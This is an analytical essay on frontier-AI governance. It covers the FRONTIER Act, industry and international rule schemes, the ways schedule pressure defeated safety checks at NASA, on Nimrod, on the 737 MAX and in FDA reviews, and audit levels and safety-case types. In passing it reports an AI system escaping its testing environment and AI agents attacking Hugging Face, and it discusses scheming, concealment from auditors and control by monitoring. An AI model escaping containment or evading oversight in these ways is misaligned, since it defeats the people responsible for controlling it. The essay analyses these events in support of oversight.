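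The yearly auditor only has to check whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily, but the IVO has to judge whether the framework is any good. It must report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has two weeks to say how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has another week to say whether the fixes are enough. If a new capability undermines a favourable finding, the IVO must report that within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

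None of this delays a release. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release about three flagship models between regular reports. The bill largely avoids the timescale argument, but only because it doesn't require approval before use, one of the defining features of heavyweight assurance.

The nearest thing to a veto is an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That means roughly a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer contested the order, the Secretary would have to justify it. This reverses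 aviation's burden of proof, so the power might be hard to use in Karnofsky's grey zone.

The IVO's standard also differs from aviation's because it accepts a developer's safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring enough medical progress could pass with a risk far above Greenblatt's 0.25%. The bill doesn't define benefits, so a developer might even bring the displacement argument into the assessment by claiming that staying ahead of careless foreign rivals is a benefit.

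The penalties may be too small to make every company comply. A breach of the auditing or IVO rules could cost up to $1 million a day. A company that barely qualifies as very large spends an average of about $9 million a day on AI development, so a single continuing breach would add up to 11% to that spending. A company that expected to beat its rivals by breaking the rules might pay that, although the Attorney General could ask a court to order it to comply.

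Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, its strictest part would take effect slowly. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable IVO was licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one. The first report could take another six months, so two years might pass before anyone read an IVO's assessment. At Anthropic's pace, a developer could release 13 flagships in that time.

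### Support, objections and progress in Congress

The sponsors promote the bill partly by saying it won't slow the industry down. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promises protection from catastrophe without slowing innovation, and Obernolte stresses clear rules and American leadership. Co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam sounds more alarmed, calling the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill an imperfect first step. Another co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cites an AI system that escaped its developer's testing environment that same week.

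The sponsors also want one national standard. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models, and more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that provision. The new bill overrides less, but it would still stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. If the federal rules were weak, states could not add stronger ones in those areas.

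Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but wants to close two loopholes. A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to count as very large, so a research venture could spend far more than $10 billion and avoid the IVO because it had nothing to sell yet. The government could also raise the $10^{26}$ threshold but never lower it. Salvador cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing power and have no obligations to the government under the bill.

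King and Salvador disagree about private assessors. King expects IVOs to compete on quality, because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. Salvador, writing about a similar idea two years before the bill, doubted that so few AI companies could support a competitive market, and worried about sharing valuable secrets with small private firms. Developers would also choose their own IVOs, and might avoid a strict one as readily as an incompetent one. The bill mainly addresses this by letting the Commerce Department revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or approved inadequate safeguards. It would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe, which should make assessors easier to recruit but give them one less reason to be careful.

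Congress has moved slowly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and lists no further action as of early September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill that month, with new language on containing models after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

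### Letting the industry write binding rules

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes a different kind of common rule, modelled on American finance. Stockbroking firms must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 competing members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves those rules and can change them.

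For AI, Thomas would give this role to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already includes every major American developer except xAI. Congress would make membership compulsory and create an agency with the final say over rules and punishments. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, for instance, its developer would have to submit further test results before release. The Forum could suspend the model and fine a developer that ignored the rule.

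This deals directly with the problem Anthropic describes. A rule could require every member to allow eight weeks for outside testing, so no member would fall behind another by obeying it. The statute would also let the companies coordinate without breaking antitrust law.

Thomas says the design also solves the "pacing problem", because the Forum could update its rules quickly. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect at once, and the government has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months. That would be a big improvement on technical standards that committees revisit every five years, but updating the rules faster wouldn't reduce the time it takes to produce safety evidence.

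The companies would also be writing rules for themselves. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, each with a lot of political influence, and suggests strong independent directors and whistleblower protection to counter this. One advantage of a small membership is that a frontier developer would attract much more attention than Bernie Madoff, who could hide his fraud among thousands of brokers. But if most members wanted a low standard, the careful ones would depend on the agency to overrule the majority.

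### Developers outside the rule

The FRONTIER Act can reach some foreign companies because it covers developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". A company couldn't escape it by moving its headquarters abroad if it still sold to Americans. Open-weight models are harder to control, because anyone can download their weights and run them privately. An emergency order could bind the developer and its partners, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded. A laboratory that gives its models away may also never earn the $5 billion at which an IVO would become involved.

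As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index.

The United States and China have agreed on little that would bind either side's developers. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. None of these steps sets a common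 standard for training or releasing a model.

How much delay a national rule can afford depends on the size of the lead. The model from the previous section needs only one more term. Let $u$ be the chance that an outsider leads when AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe, $w$ the risk if it does, and $r$ the risk if a covered developer leads:

$$R = (1-u)r + uw$$

In the earlier example, $r$ was 7.5%, and it fell to 1% if both developers adopted heavyweight assurance. Suppose $w$ is 20% and the gap between the outsider's arrival and the covered developers' has the same six-month standard deviation as before. If the covered developers have a six-month lead, $u$ is 16% and the total risk is 9.5%. A rule that delayed all covered developers by three months would cut the total to 6.9%. A twelve-month delay would raise it to 17%, because the outsider would probably arrive first.

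| Lead over outsiders | Total risk without the rule | Longest delay that still lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11.4% | 3.7 months |
| 6 months | 9.5% | 5.2 months |
| 9 months | 8.3% | 7.3 months |
| 12 months | 7.8% | 9.8 months |

These inputs are again invented, but they show that a common rule doesn't need worldwide coverage to be worthwhile. A delay of a month or two passes in every row if it produces the safety improvement, while an 18-month review like TerraPower's fails in all of them.

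The table may overstate the risk from delay. Its figures are based on outsiders advancing at the same speed whatever the leaders do, but outsiders can copy published methods and train on the leaders' outputs, so they might slow down if the leaders did. The result also depends on outsiders being more dangerous. If $w$ were 7.5%, the same as for the covered developers before the rule, the rule would lower total risk however long the delay.

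### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a way to extend a common rule across borders. An international AI organisation would set minimum standards for how governments oversee AI and certify the countries that meet them. It would leave each government to license companies and approve models in its own way.

Countries would join because staying out would be expensive. Certified countries could refuse to import goods made using AI in uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Trager and his co-authors suggest that certification might require a country to impose both restrictions, so each new member would add to the pressure on countries that hadn't joined.

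The idea comes partly from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how well governments oversee their airlines. Individual countries can enforce those standards by limiting flights by airlines whose home regulators fall short. When the FAA decided in May 2021 that Mexico's regulator did not meet the standards, Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until the FAA restored the country's rating in September 2023.

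A similar threat would be harder to carry out for AI. Officials can stop an airliner from landing, but would struggle to tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design an imported pump. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. The scheme also needs the cooperation of the countries that matter most. Mexico depended on access to American airports, whereas China is large enough to retaliate and has its own AI companies and chipmakers.

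A scheme that certified countries wouldn't answer the timescale argument either. It could stop developers from moving to wherever the rules were weakest, but assessing each model would still take as long as its national regulator required.

### Did strict rules drive other industries abroad?

*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Will Hunt's 2020 study for the University of California, Berkeley, found little evidence of a race to the bottom on AI safety in aviation. The industry had been slow and cautious about using AI where a failure could kill people. This counts against the idea that competition always undermines safety, but aviation already had strong regulators and customers who noticed crashes. Frontier AI developers began competing without such regulators. The study is also better evidence about whether companies cut corners than about whether strict rules make them leave.

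Medicine offers evidence that strict rules can spread. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness in 1962. The European Economic Community required authorisation for medicines in 1965. Some new medicines reached American patients years after British ones because the American rules were stricter, and by the 1970s critics were complaining of a "drug lag". Drug companies still kept seeking FDA approval, since they could not sell to Americans without it.

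Many shipowners, by contrast, register their vessels in countries they have little connection to, often to save on taxes and wages or to avoid stricter supervision. Other governments responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports and detaining unsafe ones. This could make registering in a lenient country less useful, though it could not stop owners from doing so.

In all three industries, governments could enforce their standards by controlling access to the airports, patients or ports that companies needed. A frontier developer that sells its models to American businesses is in a similar position, because it would lose a great deal by leaving the American market. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download would lose much less.

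## Is resisting schedule pressure what assurance is for?

Safety engineers have a reply to the displacement argument that doesn't depend on estimating who would lead. They say assurance exists to keep a system out of service until somebody has shown it to be safe, and that this matters most when people badly want to use it. In their view, assurance has failed if reviewers give way because a rival is ahead.

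Suppose a company's reviewers would catch 90% of dangerous models, but the company follows their advice only one time in five when a competitor is close. Frontier developers are nearly always close to each other, so the reviews would stop about 18% of dangerous models. Reviewers who caught only a third of dangerous models would stop more of them if the company always followed their advice.

### Safety limits from the Cold War

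Khlaaf and Myers West support the reply by pointing out that during the Cold War, when the United States had a heavily armed rival, American engineers worked out how much risk from a nuclear reactor was tolerable. They argue that AI companies now cite a "purported" race with China, which nobody has shown to be comparable, as a reason to discard the limits from that period.

The main authority they cite is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and later worked on commercial nuclear power. Starr thought President Truman had been right to use the bomb, so he was not naive about military competition. He still recommended limiting each person's yearly risk of death from nuclear power to $10^{-4}$, roughly the risk of routine living, and said designers should aim for $10^{-8}$. He also thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk,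 and the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept.

Even Greenblatt's idea of high assurance looks lenient by Starr's limits. If a company operated for ten years with a 0.25% total risk of killing everyone, each person would face an average yearly risk of $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$, two and a half times Starr's upper bound. The company would need to keep the total risk below 0.1% to meet the bound, and below one in ten million to meet the design target.

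The history is less helpful on racing. Starr formalised his approach in 1969 for power stations, not for the weapons the superpowers were racing to build. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, recount that the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for both bombs and reactors, put weapons first, and that fallout from the first bomb test reached 46 states within ten days. The United States eventually held reactors to strict limits during an arms race, but it didn't delay the bomb to meet those limits. Anyone who thinks frontier AI resembles the bomb more than the power station could argue that safety limits shouldn't delay AI either. Khlaaf and Myers West reject that comparison because they see AI as a tool for automation and decision support, not a weapon in itself.

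The two sides also worry about different dangers. Khlaaf and Myers West worry about unreliable models in weapons and critical infrastructure, and consider existential risk speculative. An unreliable targeting system harms people where an army uses it, and the army can prevent that by refusing to buy such a system from anyone. The displacement argument only works if the danger comes from whichever developer gets furthest and other people can't avoid it by declining the product. Someone who doesn't believe in that danger has little reason to worry about losing the lead, but that doesn't give someone who does believe in it a reason to stop worrying.

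### Hurrying nuclear licensing to power AI

Guerra and Khlaaf describe how AI companies' deadlines put pressure on the nuclear industry's safety rules. The companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028. A large conventional reactor supplies up to one gigawatt, and nuclear projects often take 10 to 20 years.

Guerra and Khlaaf object to three ways of closing that gap. Governments are reconsidering basic principles of radiation safety, such as the assumption that even a tiny dose adds some risk, while reducing regulators' independence. They cite the order that set the NRC's new time limits as an example of both. Companies are using language models to draft licensing documents. And promoters of new reactor designs are promising schedules that could push regulators into approving the designs too soon.

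Their objection to drafting by language models applies equally to safety cases for AI. Engineers preparing a licence application have to reason about the plant, compare possible designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. If a language model writes the explanation, the company may have a convincing document even though no one has done the reasoning. Khlaaf criticised people who see nuclear regulation as "merely burdensome paperwork" in an interview with Christiane Weihe.

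Some regulation is just paperwork, as French railway operators found when they changed their radios. Guerra and Khlaaf also go too far in saying that generative AI can't help with the aims of licensing, since engineers could write the safety argument themselves and use a model to look for flaws in it. But a government that wants faster approvals has to know which steps are clerical and which ones make engineers think, and it can't learn that just by setting a deadline.

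### Challenger and Columbia

Accident inquiries show in detail how people under pressure get around a check. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its boosters. All seven crew members died.

According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, nine flights in 1985 had already strained NASA, but it planned 15 for 1986 and wanted to reach 24 a year by 1990. NASA was so short of spare parts that it took 45 from other shuttles to get *Challenger* ready. Officials held *Challenger*'s main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Inspectors found eroded O-rings in that shuttle's boosters, but they didn't finish the inspection until four days after the review.

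After an O-ring failed to seal on a 1985 flight, NASA's booster project manager placed a formal constraint on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials who approved the Challenger launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their experience. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by standing by its advice. Instead, its managers conferred privately, one of them asked the head of engineering, Bob Lund, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and Thiokol then recommended launching.

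Lund later explained that his company had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. But that evening it was trying to prove that the booster would fail, and it couldn't. This is an example of Karnofsky's grey zone, with the burden of proof on the people who wanted to wait.

The Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch, so an organisation can override its own checks without pressure from a rival. Schedule pressure can also act more gradually than it did on the evening before the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, as summarised in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, traces both shuttle disasters to a long history of decisions by politicians, managers and engineers, made worse by poor communication between layers of NASA. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem,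 then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

Something similar happened with *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, killing another seven people. Insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA was working towards a February 2004 launch that would complete the core of the International Space Station, and that managers had a screensaver counting down to the date. Foam had struck an earlier shuttle in October 2002, but rather than ground the fleet until engineers understood the problem, managers let the flights continue and set the deadline for investigating it after *Columbia*'s launch.

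While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Board observed that engineers once again had to prove the situation was unsafe. It recommended an independent technical authority to decide on waivers, with separate funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

### Nimrod and the 737 MAX

The Nimrod accident is more awkward for advocates of safety cases, because the aircraft had one. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009, found that the safety case should have exposed the danger but was full of errors.

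BAE Systems, the contractor that prepared most of the case, had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified without making this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. Haddon-Cave found that the company had rushed the later work. He also described years of pressure within the ministry to cut costs, which had distracted officials from airworthiness. Either the ministry's project team or QinetiQ, which it had hired as an independent adviser, could have rejected the safety case. But the people involved generally assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, and treated the safety case as a way of confirming this.

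The Boeing 737 MAX's certification took five years but did not prevent two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011 to compete with Airbus's more efficient A320neo. It wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737, and promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary.

In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty data from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. In a 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report criticised the FAA for delegating much of its certification work to Boeing employees. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those employees reported potential undue pressure.

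The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the MAX, though Boeing had withheld some of the information the agency needed. The FAA had less excuse after the first crash, when its own analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. When the second MAX crashed in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

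The Regulatory Review's *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* (2019) suggests making the chief executives of aircraft manufacturers certify safety themselves. That might make them take more care, but *Challenger* is a discouraging precedent. A Thiokol executive had certified in writing that the boosters were ready to fly, and the certificate didn't mention the O-rings.

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

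Inquiries study disasters, so we can't learn from them how often people give in to schedule pressure without causing one. NASA's first six O-ring waivers, for example, did not lead to disaster. Better evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare rushed decisions with others.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

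| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

For example, if 2% of the other drugs were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The confidence interval would be wide, from 2.6% to 36%, because withdrawals are rare. FDA staff challenged the data later in 2008, and Carpenter and his co-authors corrected some of it but stood by their conclusion. Carpenter and other co-authors found a similar pattern in 2012.

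The comparison doesn't prove that haste caused the problems. Reviewers may take longest over the most worrying drugs, which would then reach the deadline more often and cause more trouble whatever the timetable. The bunching still shows that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Reviewers could also have met a deadline by asking for more evidence or refusing approval, so the pattern suggests that even an independent authority with the power to refuse may need protection from schedule pressure. But when reviews are slow, patients can also die waiting for drugs that work.

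### Starting before the model exists

Developers could avoid some of this conflict by doing assurance work earlier. Feakins and colleagues describe assurance as running through a system's whole life, from the first design decisions until it goes out of service. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, and that tests such as firing birds at the engines are only one part of the argument that they are safe.

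The developer of a frontier model might leave material about weapons out of the training data, or decide against a design whose written reasoning would be hard for people to follow. These choices are easy before training but may be very difficult afterwards. Similarly, early tests had suggested a serious flaw in the joint of *Challenger*'s boosters. If Thiokol had accepted this, engineers might have redesigned the joint years before they had to argue about whether it was too cold to launch.

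Feakins and colleagues don't estimate how much time early assurance saves, but a simple model gives an idea. Let $E$ be the weeks of safety work that a company can do during development, $F$ the weeks that need the finished model, and $D$ the length of development. If all the safety work waits until the end, it delays release by $E + F$. If the company starts early, the delay is:

$$F + \max(0,\ E - D)$$

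The table uses invented figures for 38 weeks of safety work and a 26-week development period.

| Work possible during development | Work needing the finished model | Delay if all work comes last | Delay if work starts early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 weeks | 8 weeks | 38 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 19 weeks | 19 weeks | 38 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 30 weeks | 38 weeks | 30 weeks |

Starting assurance early could save a lot of time or only a little, and nobody has measured how much of the work can be done before a frontier model is finished. Developers can do most of their security work, hazard analysis and incident planning by then. Most evidence about how the model behaves has to wait, because it applies only to the version tested. Early assurance may also slow development, for instance if engineers reject a promising design or stop training to investigate a strange result.

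Starting early could keep it possible to develop a method for detecting scheming, though it would not supply the method that is still missing. If a developer trains a model in a way that makes its written reasoning misleading, even unlimited testing at the end might not undo the damage.

### Following the letter of a rule

In reply to the critics, Karnofsky argues that strict rules can make a company less safe. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may put great effort into meeting its exact wording while neglecting its purpose.

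His example is Anthropic's old policy, which required strong protection against the theft of model weights. The company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He is happier with how the policy affected Anthropic's efforts to stop people from tricking models into helping with weapons, where the goal was hard but proved achievable. He compares this to a runner who gets a better time by trying for a personal record than by trying for a world record.

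The comparison is a good guide to motivating staff, but a limit on acceptable risk has a different purpose. If an aircraft maker can't meet the required standard, the regulator keeps the aircraft on the ground rather than setting an easier standard to encourage the maker. Karnofsky's point is a stronger objection to a detailed list of measures than to a limit on the risk itself, because engineers can follow every item on the list and still leave the system unsafe.

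Safety engineers have long had the same worry, which they call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues use the term for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises in confirming what everyone already believes, as the Nimrod's did. Greenblatt argues that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues think this complaint is really about paper safety. They see a good safety case as a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

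That answer is fair but incomplete. The Ministry of Defence had decades of experience with dangerous machinery, hired an independent adviser, and still accepted a bad safety case. Frontier developers would be writing their first safety cases under much greater commercial pressure and with weaker methods. Following established practice properly would help, but outsiders would need a way to tell whether a developer had done so.

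### Who can say no?

Khlaaf's *Why AI companies can't be trusted to self-regulate*, published in *Nature* in September 2026, argues for outside control. The AI Now Institute, where she is chief AI scientist, summarises her argument as a demand that AI companies face the independent oversight and meaningful penalties that are normal in aviation and banking. A week earlier, OpenAI had said the biggest AI companies were working on their own standards body, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026).

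Whether such a body could resist schedule pressure depends on whether companies have to comply when it refuses something. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry regulator that would be voluntary at first. While it was voluntary, a company could leave if it disliked a decision, so the regulator's decisions would only be advice, however independent it was. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he understood the pragmatic case for the proposal but wanted a clear plan for moving beyond a voluntary system.

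Companies do sometimes stop their own releases, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But the executives who cancelled it could also have released it, and they might choose differently next time. Thiokol at first accepted its engineers' advice against launching Challenger, but its managers reversed that decision half an hour later.

A single developer could make refusal harder to reverse by giving outside reviewers a contractual veto over releases, paying them in advance, and letting them publish their findings without its approval. This would help, because overruling the reviewers would become public and embarrassing. But the company could still decline to renew the contract, or rewrite its policy as Anthropic did in February 2026. A refusal backed by law would be more lasting, although the MAX shows that the official with legal authority also needs accurate information and the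 will to act.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single developer to adopt heavyweight assurance and expects it to hold under pressure. The arguments for an independent check mostly support imposing it on the whole industry.

### What the critics' reply proves

The critics are right that a rival's progress is no evidence about whether a system is safe. On the day of its release, a model is equally likely to help someone build a weapon whether Chinese developers are three months or three years behind. Reviewers who let competition change what they say about that risk make the same mistake as Thiokol's managers, who adjusted an engineering judgement to suit a scheduling decision.

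Competition may still be relevant to whether a company should take a risk it has estimated honestly. The accidents can't settle that, because none of them involved someone worse who might have created the same danger if the organization had waited. If NASA had postponed *Challenger*, nobody else would have launched it in the cold. If Boeing had delayed the MAX, airlines would probably have bought more A320neos, and passengers would have been safer. A frontier developer's rival might be more dangerous, but the critics' reply doesn't estimate by how much.

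Older industries also allow a decision-maker to accept some risk knowingly. British safety law, for instance, expects companies to reduce risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Nimrod that caught fire was supporting troops in battle, and a commander might reasonably have accepted extra danger to the crew for that purpose. But the commanders never had that choice, because the safety case had not made them aware of the danger.

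A developer that goes ahead because of its rivals is asking everyone else to accept one risk to avoid a larger one. The displacement argument might sometimes justify that choice, but it can't justify failing to assess the first risk, or leaving that assessment to people whose bonuses depend on the launch date.

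## Can the rigour of assurance be matched to the risk?

Even aircraft makers don't check everything on board as strictly as the flight controls. DO-178C, the current version of the aviation software standard, sets no requirements for software whose faults could not affect safety. An AI developer that copied aviation faithfully would therefore do much less work on some models than on others, and could release the low-risk ones sooner.

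### How engineers set the level

Engineers using IEC 61508 choose one of its four safety integrity levels according to how much risk a safety function has to remove. Under the standard, they measure failures per hour for functions that run continuously, and per use for functions that rarely have to act.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use | Chance of failing when needed, if needed no more than once a year |
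|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once in ten years without an automatic shut-off, and the company will tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. The shut-off can then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it at level 2. Engineers can't choose a level without knowing both how often the accident would happen without protection and how often it can be tolerated. For a frontier model, nobody has a reliable figure for the unprotected rate, and governments haven't agreed on a tolerable one.

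DO-178C sorts software into levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Each level has a list of objectives that the developer must show have been met, such as that the code meets its detailed requirements. Some objectives need a check by someone other than the person who did the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
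| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew much less able to fly | 69 | 18 |
| C | A significantly smaller safety margin or heavier workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The work increases unevenly with the potential harm. Moving from level D to level C adds 36 objectives, while moving from C to A adds only nine. But level A requires six times as many independent checks as level C, and its tests are stricter. For example, a line of code might raise the wing spoilers if the wheels are on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or an automatic setting is on. At level C, testers must run the line at least once. At level B, they must show the decision coming out both true and false, which takes two tests. At level A, they must show that each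 of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own, which takes at least four.

Engineers can choose an assurance level for aircraft software before anyone writes the code, because they know what the software will do. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so proposals for frontier AI need another way to match rigour to risk.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The levels describe how confident the auditor can be in its findings, so a high-level audit might find with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The auditor mostly believes what the company says at the lowest level and assumes that the company may be cheating at the highest.

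| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | Likely to find | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
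| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, full safety cases, staff interviews | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results, rules that staff ignore | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything about every model, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
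| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting their secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment, and they were unsure of both dates. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which might mean any company that has, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

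An AAL-1 audit that took four weeks, the time METR had with GPT-5, would fit between Anthropic's flagship releases. An AAL-2 audit would not fit if Anthropic had to wait for a new one before each release. The fee is a weak argument against an audit at either level. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top size tier spends at least $9 million a day on AI development, so a $1 million audit would cost less than it spends in three hours.

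Brundage and colleagues don't say which level of assurance each kind of system needs, but they suggest a higher one where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. A close race creates such an incentive, so by this criterion it calls for a stricter audit, although in the displacement argument it is a reason to do less.

### How much a safety case has to prove

Another way to sort models is by what they could do. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare an AI system with a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is a baby who can't walk yet, the owner has little to prove. An adult robber has to be in jail, or so committed to obeying the law that jail is unnecessary. Failing that, the owner can hire a security firm and take its manager's word that the diamond is safe. These correspond to four kinds of argument:

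1. **Inability.** The model could not cause a catastrophe even if anyone could download it and use it without restrictions.
2. **Control.** The model might cause one if left alone, but monitoring and other restrictions prevent it.
3. **Trustworthiness.** The model could cause one despite the restrictions, but it reliably behaves as intended.
4. **Deference.** People can no longer judge the model for themselves, but an AI adviser with a proven record of honesty and good judgement vouches for it.

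Developers know most about making the first argument. A team of experts lists ways in which the model, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe. They then design safe tasks that the model would have to manage first, such as spotting a flaw in a login system from a description. They train the model on examples of people doing these tasks, to give it every chance to succeed. If it still fails, it probably lacks the ability. The developer also has to leave a margin, because users will find better tools and prompts after release. The margin is wide if the model fails even an easy version of a cyberattack, but almost nonexistent if it only just fails at the real attack.

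Clymer and colleagues rate this argument as strong and fairly practical, but expect it to stop working as models improve. They think a model that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. They rated arguments of all four kinds on whether they could be used soon, gave strong evidence and would still work for very powerful AI, and none got top marks on all three.

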